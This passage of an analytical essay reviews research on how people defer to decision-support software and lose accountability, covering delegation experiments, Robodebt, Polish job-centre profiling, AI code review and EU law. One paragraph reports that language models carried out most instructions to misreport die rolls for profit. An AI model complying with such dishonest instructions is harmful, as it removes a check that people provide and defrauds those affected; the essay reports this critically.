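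In the survey experiments by Ozer and colleagues, by contrast, agreeing with an algorithm did not protect a judge from blame. The kind of harm may explain the difference. People can easily imagine that an algorithm introduced racial bias into a decision, whereas a judge who frees a repeat drunk driver seems to have overlooked an obvious danger himself. This is a guess, which an experiment could test by varying only the kind of harm.

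All of these participants judged imaginary people, with no money at stake. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) gave 149 people at a German university ten visual puzzles, then told each of them that the result would determine whether another participant received extra money. Participants could submit their own answers or delegate. One group could delegate to another participant, and the other to an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to perform as well as the people in the room.

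The participants whose money was at stake could then raise or lower the delegator's pay by up to 40 units, or €4. They did not yet know what the delegator had done or whether it had worked, so they chose an amount for every possibility.

| What happened | Average change in pay, human group | Average change in pay, algorithm group |
|---|---|---|
| Used own answers, success | +20.3 | +23.8 |
| Delegated, success | +20.9 | +27.0 |
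| Used own answers, failure | +7.3 | +8.5 |
| Delegated, failure | +8.3 | +13.0 |

Feier and colleagues emphasise the failures and conclude that people can escape punishment more easily by delegating to machines. People who delegated to an algorithm that failed earned 4.4 units more than people who failed on their own, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.041). Those who delegated to a person who failed earned about 1 unit more, which could easily be chance.

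The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it appears. The averages are all positive, so the delegators gained a larger reward, and on average nobody lost money even after a failure. More importantly, the researchers tested the human group and the algorithm group separately. An effect can be significant in only one group without differing between the two. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the difference between the two effects at about 3.5 units, with a *p*-value of around 0.2, so chance could easily have produced it. Participants in the algorithm group also gave about 3 units more for successful delegation than for success alone, so some of them may simply have approved of using the algorithm.

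The study did not show that people delegated to the algorithm to avoid responsibility. In the algorithm group 56% delegated, compared with 46% in the human group, but this difference was not significant either. Participants were more likely to delegate if they thought they had done badly on the puzzles, which is a good reason to do so.

### Telling a machine to cheat

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments, in four main studies, on people who give a machine instructions. In the first study, 597 Americans watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, while one who lied and reported ten sixes earned 60.

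Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The rest had a machine report for them, and instructed it in one of three ways:

- They wrote a rule for each roll, such as "if the die shows 1, report 6".
- They chose one of three sets of example reports from which the machine would learn. One set was honest, one was partly dishonest, and one contained only sixes.
- They set a goal on a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

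In the second study, 801 people did the same task, but those offered a machine could decline to use it. About half delegated, and the results below cover only those who did and a comparison group who had no machine. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a person and a language model.

| How the rolls were reported | Honest participants | 95% confidence interval |
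|---|---|---|
| By the participant | About 95% | 90–98% in study 1, 93–99% in study 2 |
| By a machine following rules | About 75% | 67–81% and 67–84% |
| By a machine learning from examples | About 50% | 43–60% and 37–58% |
| By a machine pursuing a goal | About 15% | 8–19% and 10–25% |
| By a person or language model following written instructions | About 75% | 72–78% in study 3 |

The last figure relies on how participants classified their own instructions. Independent readers judged 40% of the instructions dishonest, which would leave 60% honest.

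Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the moral discomfort of cheating. Someone who writes a rule has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine and avoid thinking of herself as a liar. This explanation fits the low honesty with examples and goals, but it does not explain why honesty also dropped from 95% to 75% with explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected.

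The percentages also depend on the choices available. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so random settings would have been honest about 14% of the time, close to the 15% the researchers found. Random choices among the sets of examples would have been honest a third of the time. Köbis and colleagues guarded against this by also comparing the total of the reported rolls, and their main findings held. The large effect of vague instructions is therefore probably real, but "85% of people cheat when they use a dial" would be a poor summary of it.

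In the third study, participants did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked people to. In a fourth, participants gave instructions for declaring income subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They intended a machine to declare 82.9% of the income and a person to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

People who received the instructions carried out only about 25–40% of requests for full cheating, even though the researchers paid them to comply. Language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) carried out about 60–95%, though much newer models have since replaced them, so these rates may no longer apply. Explicitly banning misreporting at the end of the user's instructions reduced compliance the most. A person given a task may refuse it, and delegating to a compliant machine instead removes this check.

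Participants here gave the instruction and the machine acted, so none of them had to decide whether a recommendation was right. The caseworker therefore has little in common with the person at the dial, but her manager has more. A manager who asks a supplier to tune the software to "recover more money" never has to name an honest claimant who should lose his payment, and can be sincerely surprised when one loses it.

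The experiments also do not show that participants *felt* less responsible. Köbis and colleagues asked many exploratory questions about moral emotions and found no clear pattern in the answers. Deniability remains a plausible explanation of the behaviour, but the participants' reported feelings provide no direct evidence for it. In each of the last two studies, 74% of participants said they would prefer to do the task themselves in future rather than hand it over.

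In other experiments, people who delegated to a machine sometimes behaved more selfishly and sometimes more cooperatively. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* describes a dictator game in which about 35% of participants chose to involve ChatGPT in dividing $10, even though this made the experiment much longer. They gave significantly less than those who didn't, but this may be because selfish people were more interested in involving it. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that delegation made people more cooperative in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avert a shared loss.

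### From less responsibility to less accountability

People who feel less responsible are sometimes right. The students who worked with a good system did contribute less, and said so. If the caseworker's software is excellent and she rarely improves on it, she would be wrong to take credit for every correct decision. She gives up accountability only if she also concludes that she owes the claimant less of an explanation.

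One question in Douer and Meyer's experiments comes close to testing this. Students rated, again from 1 to 7, whether "a human remains responsible for the classification process" when using the system. In the first experiment, the average rating was 5.9 for the less accurate system. For the accurate system, it was 5.0 among students who were good at the task and 4.3 among those who were not. In the second experiment, the average was 5.2 for the overcautious system and 4.0 for the one that matched the students' priorities.

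So agreement weakened as the system became more useful, although no average fell below the middle of the scale. If the students took "responsible" to mean having a duty to answer for the decision, this result is worrying, because that duty comes with the job. A doctor owes her patient just as full an explanation after the hospital buys a better scanner. But some students may have taken "responsible" to mean "making a difference", and then their ratings were sensible.

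No participant in these experiments had to justify a decision to the person it affected. The students in Tel Aviv rated statements, the deciders in Jena moved a slider, and the delegators in Feier and colleagues' study had their pay adjusted without giving any reasons. In a direct test, some people would decide real claims with advice from software and others with advice from a colleague, while researchers recorded who opened the files. Each claimant would then question the person who had decided the claim, and an independent panel would dock that person's pay for an inadequate answer. If the people advised by software opened fewer files and more often answered by pointing to their adviser, that would be good evidence that algorithms in particular lead people to give up accountability. The existing experiments support the weaker claim that people feel less responsible for a decision when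 they share it, including when they share it with a machine.

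## Why does the effect make systems harder to control for designers and for organisations that use them?

Designers and managers control a decision support system partly through the people who use it. When a caseworker overrides a fraud score, she protects the claimant and warns the designers and her managers that the software may be wrong. If she stops forming her own judgement, they lose both the correction and the warning, and may take the lack of overrides as a sign that the software works.

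### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding anyone accountable for harms involving computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies them to machine learning.

*Many hands* is the difficulty of finding out who is to blame when many people contributed. One team collects the data, another chooses a type of model, others train many versions and keep the one with the best test results, and others monitor it in use. They often start from a general-purpose model that another company trained. If the fraud software treats people with irregular earnings unfairly, the cause could be any of these teams' choices or the way those choices combined. Cooper and colleagues think such harms are hard but not impossible to trace.

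*Bugs* become a barrier to accountability when developers treat errors as an unavoidable part of programming that nobody has to answer for. Machine learning makes this view more plausible, because a statistical model will always get some cases wrong. If a model for detecting skin cancer is right 94% of the time in both tests and hospitals, its developers can call every missed tumour expected. But somebody decided that 94% was good enough, and a patient can ask that person to justify the decision.

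Nissenbaum's third barrier is the *computer as scapegoat*. Once people have blamed the computer, they tend to underestimate what anyone else did. She compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The caseworker blames the computer when she tells the claimant that the system flagged his case. Developers can do the same, for example by blaming the randomness in how a model learns.

*Ownership without liability* means that software companies defend their property rights in a product but use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for the harm it does. Some companies also cite trade secrecy to keep out independent auditors. Cooper and colleagues add that a manufacturer can scapegoat the user, and give accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot as an example.

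These barriers concern who answers for a harm, but they also weaken control before it happens. Developers who never expect to answer for a mistake have less reason to look for it. The substitution effect makes this worse. When a caseworker says only that "the system flagged it", the claimant has no specific error to raise with the agency and its supplier. A caseworker who had read the file might have told him that the software had merged his records with another man's.

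Professions can lower the barriers to accountability. Cooper and colleagues point out that computer scientists could have dismissed discriminatory predictions as bugs or as an unavoidable property of statistics. Many instead came to expect developers to find and correct such predictions.

### The interface as a moral buffer

The design of an interface can make it easier for users to stop seeing decisions as their own. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) calls an interface or automated recommendation a "moral buffer" when it lets people distance themselves ethically from their actions.

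One of Cummings's examples is APACHE, a tool that hospitals use to estimate when further treatment would be futile. Its designers recommended it only for consultation. She fears that overworked staff who have seen it make accurate predictions will start to follow it by default and tell themselves that the computer decided to turn off the life support. The tool would then work as an automatic system, although its designers built it to advise and never changed its code.

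She also describes military mission-planning software whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. She thinks such a graphic helps detach planners from the deaths they are planning. She reports no test of this, and the dog may only have irritated them.

Much of her evidence concerns distance. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, participants were more willing to give what they believed were electric shocks when the victim was out of sight. This supports the idea that remoteness weakens restraint, but it doesn't show that computers have a special effect. A caseworker who sees only a claimant's name and score would be just as remote from the claimant if she worked from a paper list.

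Cummings also cites interviews with 29 male computer science students as evidence that even experienced users hold computers partly responsible for errors, but only 21% of the students did so consistently. In the Jena experiment, people felt about as responsible alongside a computer as alongside another person, which is another reason to think that a colleague or a committee could be a moral buffer too.

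### Who is able to find a mistake?

Designers also decide, sometimes without noticing, who will be able to answer for mistakes. Every way of making decisions produces mistakes, and somebody has to notice them, judge how much they matter and correct them. Users can do this only if the software is designed to allow it.

One version of the fraud software shows the caseworker only the words "high risk" and a button that stops the payment. Another shows her which records raised the score and how the claimant compares with people whose claims turned out to be honest. It also lets her change an entry to see how the score responds, reopen an old case, and send a correction to the supplier. An agency that gives her the second version, and enough time to use it, can fairly expect her to answer for mistakes. With the first version, she has almost no way to find mistakes, so the supplier should answer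 for them.

The supplier's model may be too complex to explain, but that doesn't help the caseworker find its mistakes. It is a reason for caution about selling the model to a benefits office.

Designers cannot foresee every situation in which people will use their software. *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs, 2024) gives the example of delivery routes. A manager who plans routes by hand seldom finds the shortest one, which leaves drivers some slack to adapt their day a little. Software that minimises distance removes that slack. The analyst who wrote it may never have thought about where a driver wants to stop for lunch, while an experienced manager would have heard complaints about it. Even conscientious designers therefore depend on users who still notice what the model leaves out.

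### How a low override rate comes to look like accuracy

Bellenguez and colleagues argue that when analysts and decision-makers share responsibility, some problems end up with neither, because each group assumes that the other is dealing with them. In decision support, this can turn into a loop:

1. Designers know that the software makes errors and count on users to catch them.
2. Users assume that the designers have tested the software properly, so they check few cases.
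3. Users record few overrides. They miss some errors, and let others stand because a wrong override would bring them more blame.
4. Managers and designers read the low override rate as proof that the software is accurate.
5. Managers allow less time for checking, or tell staff how accurate the software is, and staff check even less.

Some arithmetic shows how misleading the rate can be. A caseworker overrides a wrong flag only if she opens the file, recognises the error and decides to act on it. If she never overrides a correct flag, then

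Override rate = error rate × share of files opened × share of errors recognised × share acted on

Suppose the software flags 2,000 claims in each of these offices:

| | Wrong flags | Files opened | Errors recognised in opened files | Recognised errors overridden | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful office with good software | 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6 |
| Hurried office with poor software | 100 | 20% | 50% | 60% | 6 |
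| Hurried office after managers praise the software | 100 | 10% | 50% | 60% | 3 |

The first two offices report the same override rate, 0.3%, but the hurried office wrongly stops 94 payments while the careful office wrongly stops none. Managers in the hurried office then announce that 99.7% of flags are right. Staff respond by opening half as many files, which halves the override rate and makes the software appear to have improved.

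The errors can also get into the software's training data. If an office records every stopped claim as fraud unless the claimant appeals, and the supplier trains the next version on those records, honest people who never appealed become examples of fraud.

Experiments support some of the steps in this loop, but no study described here traces the whole loop through a real organisation, so it remains an argument. Organisations can also avoid it. Staff at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County did not follow many of the wrong scores they saw. Managers who re-check a random sample of flagged files, including those that nobody overrode, would soon learn whether their own staff are catching the system's errors.

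### People who are there to approve

Some organisations give their staff so little room to disagree with the system that the override rate is almost bound to be low. In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) calls a system "quasi-automated" when it includes a person only to rubber-stamp an otherwise automated decision.

One of Wagner's examples is a police officer who searches air passengers after software has analysed their booking records and social media. In theory, the officer can ignore the software's tips. Wagner doubts that this happens often, partly because the police also use the searches to test whether the software picks out the right people. Time is also short, since border guards in the EU have an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. His evidence that officers follow every tip comes largely from conversations with people who know the field,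 so it is suggestive at best.

Seconds can matter even more in a vehicle or a war. Wagner cites research in which drivers of partly self-driving cars needed about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. A driver can do little about an accident that develops in five seconds. Cummings notes that operators of the Patriot missile system in the Iraq war had 10 seconds to veto the computer's solution. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people.

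By Wagner's criteria, a system is more likely to be quasi-automated if the person who operates it:

1. has little time for each decision
2. is poorly qualified for the task
3. carries a lot of legal liability if the system fails
4. gets little support, psychological or otherwise, for demanding work
5. has to adapt to the system, instead of the system serving her
6. lacks relevant information
7. lacks the authority to change decisions, or rarely uses it.

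Liability alone is weak evidence that someone is a rubber stamp, since surgeons carry a great deal of it and still exercise their own judgement. It is more suspicious when the other signs are also present, because the organisation may then be keeping the person on mainly to take the blame. Rarely changing a decision is also ambiguous, as the careful office in the table shows. Authority, time and information are better evidence because managers can check them directly, without having to interpret an override rate.

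Legal safeguards for fully automated decisions may not apply when a person is involved, so Wagner would extend them to cases where that person barely has the time or training to decide.

### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, job centres in Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* reports that the software used 24 pieces of information, including age, gender, disability and length of unemployment, and scored each from 0 to 8. Some of the information came from an interview with a clerk. The questions sounded open, but the clerk had to pick from fixed answers, such as a list of 22 obstacles to returning to work. Based on the total score, the software put 2% of people in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

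The software was meant to advise clerks, who would make the final decision. Clerks reportedly changed the profile in only 0.58% of cases. Niklas's account suggests that it isn't safe to conclude from this figure either that the software was nearly always right, as a government that believed in it might, or that clerks had stopped thinking, as a critic might.

The rules made it difficult to change a person's profile, so a clerk who disagreed with one might have left it unchanged. Niklas also reports that the software did not match the law, including in its rules for changing a profile. Unelected programmers had therefore helped decide how much discretion clerks would have.

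Clerks also used the software in different ways. Many treated the computer's decision as final. Others treated profiling as one part of a broader diagnosis, and some adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person expected. Niklas does not explain how they did this, but a clerk who had learned which answers led to which profile could have chosen the answers that produced the profile she wanted, and would then have had nothing to override.

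If clerks did this, 0.58% understates their influence on the results. The figure also cannot show how many of the unchanged profiles clerks had thought about.

By Wagner's criteria, the system looks quasi-automated because clerks had limited power to change a profile and had to fit people's circumstances into fixed answers. Clerks may also have lacked the information these criteria require, because the authorities kept the scoring rules confidential until a court ruled on the matter. However, Niklas discusses what this secrecy meant for unemployed people, not what clerks knew. He does not report how much time, training or support the clerks had, or what liability they faced.

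The label "quasi-automated" doesn't fit the clerks who made their own diagnosis. The same software could be quasi-automated for one clerk and genuine decision support for another, and an official who saw only the override rate could not have told how each clerk was using it.

### Losing the ability to disagree

People who stop judging cases may eventually become worse at judging them. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* on four Polish centres that had started to use AI during colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the AI.

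The doctors were experienced, which makes the drop more worrying. But the study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop. The study also measured skill, not accountability, but a doctor who misses more growths when working alone will probably be less able to tell when the AI has missed one. The share of errors recognised in the formula for the override rate would then fall, making the software look better.

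Bellenguez and colleagues suggest that people lose ethical skill in a similar way. Managers who see delivery routes only through the software get little practice at noticing what is unfair to a driver, and new recruits may never learn to notice it. They may also fail to see that the model needs changing. For example, research has linked digital management systems to greater isolation among lorry drivers, yet Bellenguez and colleagues say most of the software gives managers no direct way to adjust for it. No measurements support this argument, but if it is right, designers won't receive reports of what their models are missing, because users will no longer notice it.

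### More work than anyone can review

Even skilled reviewers can fall behind when software produces more than they can read. Programmers have run into this problem early because AI now writes much of the code they are supposed to check. A developer proposes a change in a "pull request", and a colleague normally reviews it before it joins the main code.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses between 54,000 and 162,000 completed pull requests per quarter from open-source AI research projects. People typically reviewed requests with traces of AI less often than other requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. When they did review a request, they wrote about half as many comments per thousand lines of code as in early 2024. The rate of comments also fell for code with no trace of AI. Reviewers may have spread their attention more thinly across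 all code, or AI may have written some of that code without leaving a trace.

A company can also have AI review the code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study of developers, found no evidence that this eliminates the difficulty. The interviews suggest that developers turn to AI review because they already have too much to read.

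### Twice as many changes and no more reverts

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity with AI within a year. The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. People reviewed a smaller share of this output, and quality did not visibly suffer.

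The company kept up mainly by handing review to software:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a human-written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests also roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. If the "before" shares are right for early 2025, the number of requests with a human comment still rose by about two-thirds, and the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

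The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly, whereas a fall in quality should have raised it. He and colleagues also found that in the two weeks after the company accepted one of their AI-written changes, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same code repository than to open a new feature there. This is a rough test, because the researchers had no data on which files each request changed.

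He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, which seems fair. Their results are evidence against the fear that less human review must quickly lead to broken software.

The revert share has some of the same weaknesses as the override rate. A team reverts a change only after someone notices a fault and traces it to that change, and fewer people were now reading the code. Developers can also repair a fault without reverting the change. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall, though He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with new faults or old ones. The revert share also misses code that works today but will be hard to maintain. Still, software faults are more likely to be noticed than wrongly stopped payments, because a broken program often fails in front of customers who complain.

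The reviewers were still putting in effort. When He and colleagues compared requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to completion. Reviewers also often approved requests without comment before AI wrote most of the code, and a reviewer who leaves no comment may still have read every line.

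The study leaves open who could explain a particular change. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. Suppose one of them exposes customers' data, and a customer asks why the company released the change. The developer who opened the request may not know why the code works as it does. The colleague who approved it may have trusted the automated review, and no colleague approved about a third of requests. The company could point to its low revert share, which is a reason to trust its process in general but doesn't explain why it released this change.

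Managers could answer part of that question if they had decided in advance which changes need no human reviewer, and could defend that decision. They would then be accountable for the policy, even if nobody could account for each line of code. If managers instead let reviewers get into the habit of approving whatever the software had passed, but still listed those reviewers as the approvers, the managers would be in the same position as the benefits agency that keeps a caseworker's name on its letters.

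## What does it do to the people about whom decisions are made?

The claimant whose payment the caseworker stopped is a decision subject, a person about whom someone else makes a decision. To contest the decision, he needs:

1. notice that someone has made a decision and that software played a part in it
2. reasons detailed enough for him to show that one of them is wrong
3. someone with the power to change the result
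4. a fresh judgement from that person, who has to consider his case again instead of repeating the first answer.

An agency can provide notice and reasons by letter. Suppose the claimant learns from his letter that the software scored his claim as high risk, mainly because of regular deposits he had not declared. He rings to explain that his brother is paying his half of their rent. The caseworker has the authority to restore the payment but doesn't, because she treats the score as having settled the matter. He appeals, and a reviewer opens the same file, sees the same score and confirms the decision.

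The claimant knew what had happened and why, and he had a good answer, but nobody considered it. If the reviewer defers to the score as the caseworker did, the appeal only repeats the first decision.

Suppose the agency wrongly stops payments to 100 people, all of them appeal, and a reviewer who reads a file recognises the mistake 80% of the time. If she reads every file, 80 people get their money back. If she reads a quarter of the files and confirms the score in the rest, only 20 do. If the other 80 appeal again to a reviewer who works the same way, 16 more get their money back. The two reviews together correct 36 mistakes, fewer than half the 80 that one reviewer would correct by reading every file.

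### How Robodebt calculated debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows what happens when people lack nearly all of these conditions. A royal commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, reported on it in 2023. The report's overview, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length, describes how the Department of Human Services compared the incomes welfare recipients had declared with those their employers had reported to the tax office.

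The department had done this for years, but a mismatch used to be only the start of an inquiry. Each year, officers picked about 20,000 files with the strongest signs of overpayment, read them, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for more precise records. Under Robodebt, the department planned to pursue 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, and it treated the tax office figure as correct unless the recipient disproved it.

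Employers reported income for a long period, often a whole year, but the law based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight. The system estimated fortnightly earnings by dividing the reported income evenly across the period.

In an invented example, a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of a year. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the other 13 and truthfully declares no income. Under the example's rules, recipients may earn $150 a fortnight and lose 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that.

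| In each fortnight on benefits | What happened | What averaging implied |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit overpaid | $0 | $175 |

Over 13 fortnights, the false overpayment comes to $2,275. With the scheme's 10% penalty, the student's debt would be $2,502.50, although she owed nothing. The software's arithmetic is correct, but it relies on the false assumption that she earned the same amount every fortnight. An officer could have tested that assumption by asking her employer for payslips.

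### Who had to disprove the debt?

Under Robodebt, recipients had to find payslips, sometimes for work done five years earlier, though the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some people did not want a former boss to know they had claimed benefits.

Many recipients never received proper notice. The department wrote to old postal addresses, or to online accounts that people had stopped checking, and in its 2015 pilots only about 40% of recipients made contact. Others logged on and correctly confirmed their annual income, with no warning that the department would average it and use it against them. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

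The debt notices did not explain the calculation. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters to force people to respond online. One recipient stated in court submissions, available from Victoria Legal Aid, that the department used its powers to get records from her employer only after she sued.

People who reached the Administrative Appeals Tribunal could get a fresh judgement. Several of its members set debts aside because averaging alone could not prove what someone had earned. The department then corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal, and because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, other recipients could not easily learn of them. According to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023), Terry Carney, a tribunal member who repeatedly ruled against the scheme,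 applied for reappointment and did not get it.

In *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), a chapter of *Money, Power, and AI*, Carney put the share of robodebts that external tribunals corrected at 0.05%. Recipients could first ask for an internal review, but reviewers often concentrated on very basic errors, such as the department misrecording whether someone was part of a couple. In a Swedish student welfare programme, by contrast, case officers explained income discrepancies and let students correct wrong information immediately.

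### How officials accounted for the system

Robodebt is an imperfect example of the substitution effect. Its designers wanted to remove officers from the process, so in most cases no officer was there to defer to the output. But in a manual version the department had run in 2015, staff handled the cases and still raised debts from tax office figures when recipients did not respond. Having staff made little difference because the procedure did not require them to find out what recipients had earned.

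Senior officials did have judgements to make. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was necessary. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, the Department of Social Services supplied a new legal opinion that supported averaging "as a last resort". The department running the scheme had a good deal of input into the Ombudsman's report, which found that the scheme's rules reflected the law. Ministers and officials then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

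Paul McBride, a former manager in the policy department, told the royal commission it was "not his responsibility" to stop the scheme, The New Daily's *Senior official claims department was double crossed on legality of robodebt* (2023) reported. He had advised in 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law, and had learned in January 2017 that another department was using it anyway. Counsel asked Kathryn Campbell, who had headed that department, whether it troubled her that averaging would create debts that did not exist. She replied, "I was troubled that citizens weren't able to engage with the system," according to InQld's *Robodebt bureaucrats 'not troubled' by accuracy doubts raised over welfare debts* (2022). Her answer made the false debts sound like a problem with how recipients had responded.

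Some of the conduct was worse than a failure to judge. The *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, from Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), reports on six people whom the royal commission had referred to the NACC. The NACC found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading others, one misleading policy officials in 2015 and the other the Ombudsman in 2017. It did not refer them for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct.

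People who mislead others about a system have not let its output replace their judgement. Robodebt is therefore better evidence of what people lose when nobody examines their case than of how officials come to rely on software.

The scheme ended after two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

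### A human who takes the decision outside the rules

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it.

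Even under the exceptions for contracts and consent, the organisation must provide safeguards. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) lists these as human intervention, a chance for the person to express their point of view, and a right to contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must also contain suitable safeguards.

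The word "solely" leaves the same gap here as in the Council of Europe's draft convention. If a caseworker clicks "confirm" before a payment stops, the agency can argue that the claimant has none of these protections, even if Wagner would call the system quasi-automated. European data protection authorities have advised that token involvement does not count, but a claimant can rarely see what the caseworker did in her four minutes.

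The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. If Article 22 covered only the bank's refusal, the applicant could not get a proper explanation from anyone, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

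This test depends on how people use a score, so a case does not automatically fall outside Article 22 because a person formally makes the decision. The test does not settle the caseworker's case, however, because the judgment concerned a score that one company supplied to another for decisions about contracts. A court might take a different view of software that a public agency runs itself. The test also does not distinguish careful reliance from deference, since a bank that had checked the scores against its own records and could defend using them might still draw strongly on them.

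Even a claimant who wins this argument gets human intervention as his safeguard, and that person might defer to the score too.

### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives rights to people affected by certain decisions, whereas Article 14 concerns the people who oversee a system. Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer, an organisation using a system, takes "on the basis of the output" of most kinds of high-risk AI system. High-risk uses include decisions about public benefits and credit. A person who is significantly affected by such a decision, and who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not require the decision to be based solely on the system's output, so an agency would have to answer a benefits claimant's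 request even if a caseworker had been involved.

Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and credit. The proposal did not change the date of Article 86, but it delayed the article that defines which systems are high-risk. Under the proposal, a claimant in December 2026 would have a right to an explanation in principle, but it is doubtful whether they could use it yet.

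Article 86 also gives him only a right to reasons for the decision. It does not oblige anyone to reconsider it, so any right to reconsideration has to come from another law.

In Australia, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear path to review for people affected by automated decisions, plain-language explanations, and access for independent experts to the underlying rules. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that independent MP Kate Chaney has introduced a bill to put these recommendations into law. According to Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), the bill would also let humans override automated decisions, but the government was unlikely to support it because it was developing its own safeguards. Even if the bill passed, the power to override would help claimants only if someone was willing to use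 it.

### Could a court recognise automation bias?

In judicial review, a court examines whether an official decided lawfully, usually without deciding the case itself. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, identify existing principles of British law that could apply when an official relies too much on software, although courts had not yet used them for this purpose:

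- *Relevant considerations.* An official must take account of what matters to the decision. A caseworker who looks only at the score may ignore a letter that explains the deposits.
- *Fettering discretion.* An official with a choice must not bind herself to a fixed rule. A caseworker who stops every payment with a high score may have done so.
- *Duty of inquiry.* An official must inform herself adequately about the facts, which may mean opening the file.

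The principle about relevant considerations is probably the easiest for a claimant to use. If the decision takes no account of his letter, he can point to the letter, and the court does not have to ask why the caseworker overlooked it. A claim that staff depend too much on the software is harder to prove. Kazim and Tomlinson expect few officials to admit that they just followed the computer, so a claimant would need records showing how often staff depart from its output. The agency may not have collected or published those records. Even if he had them, a low override rate would prove little on its own, as the Polish job centres showed.

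The Robodebt litigation shows a way around this problem. The Federal Court declared that averaged income could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. The declaration concerned what the output could prove, so nobody had to establish what any official was thinking. This approach works well against a calculation that could never support the decision, but less well against a fraud score that is usually right and that a caseworker may lawfully consider with other evidence.

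Parliaments can look for the problem earlier. Drafting guidance from Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026) notes that Senate committees examine whether an automated system could restrict an official's discretion by applying fixed criteria inflexibly. Because the committees review the text of a bill, they can find this risk but not habits that staff develop later.

Winning in court may not be enough either. A court that finds a decision unlawful will often send it back to the agency, where the claimant again needs someone to read his file.

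### Can an explanation shift the blame?

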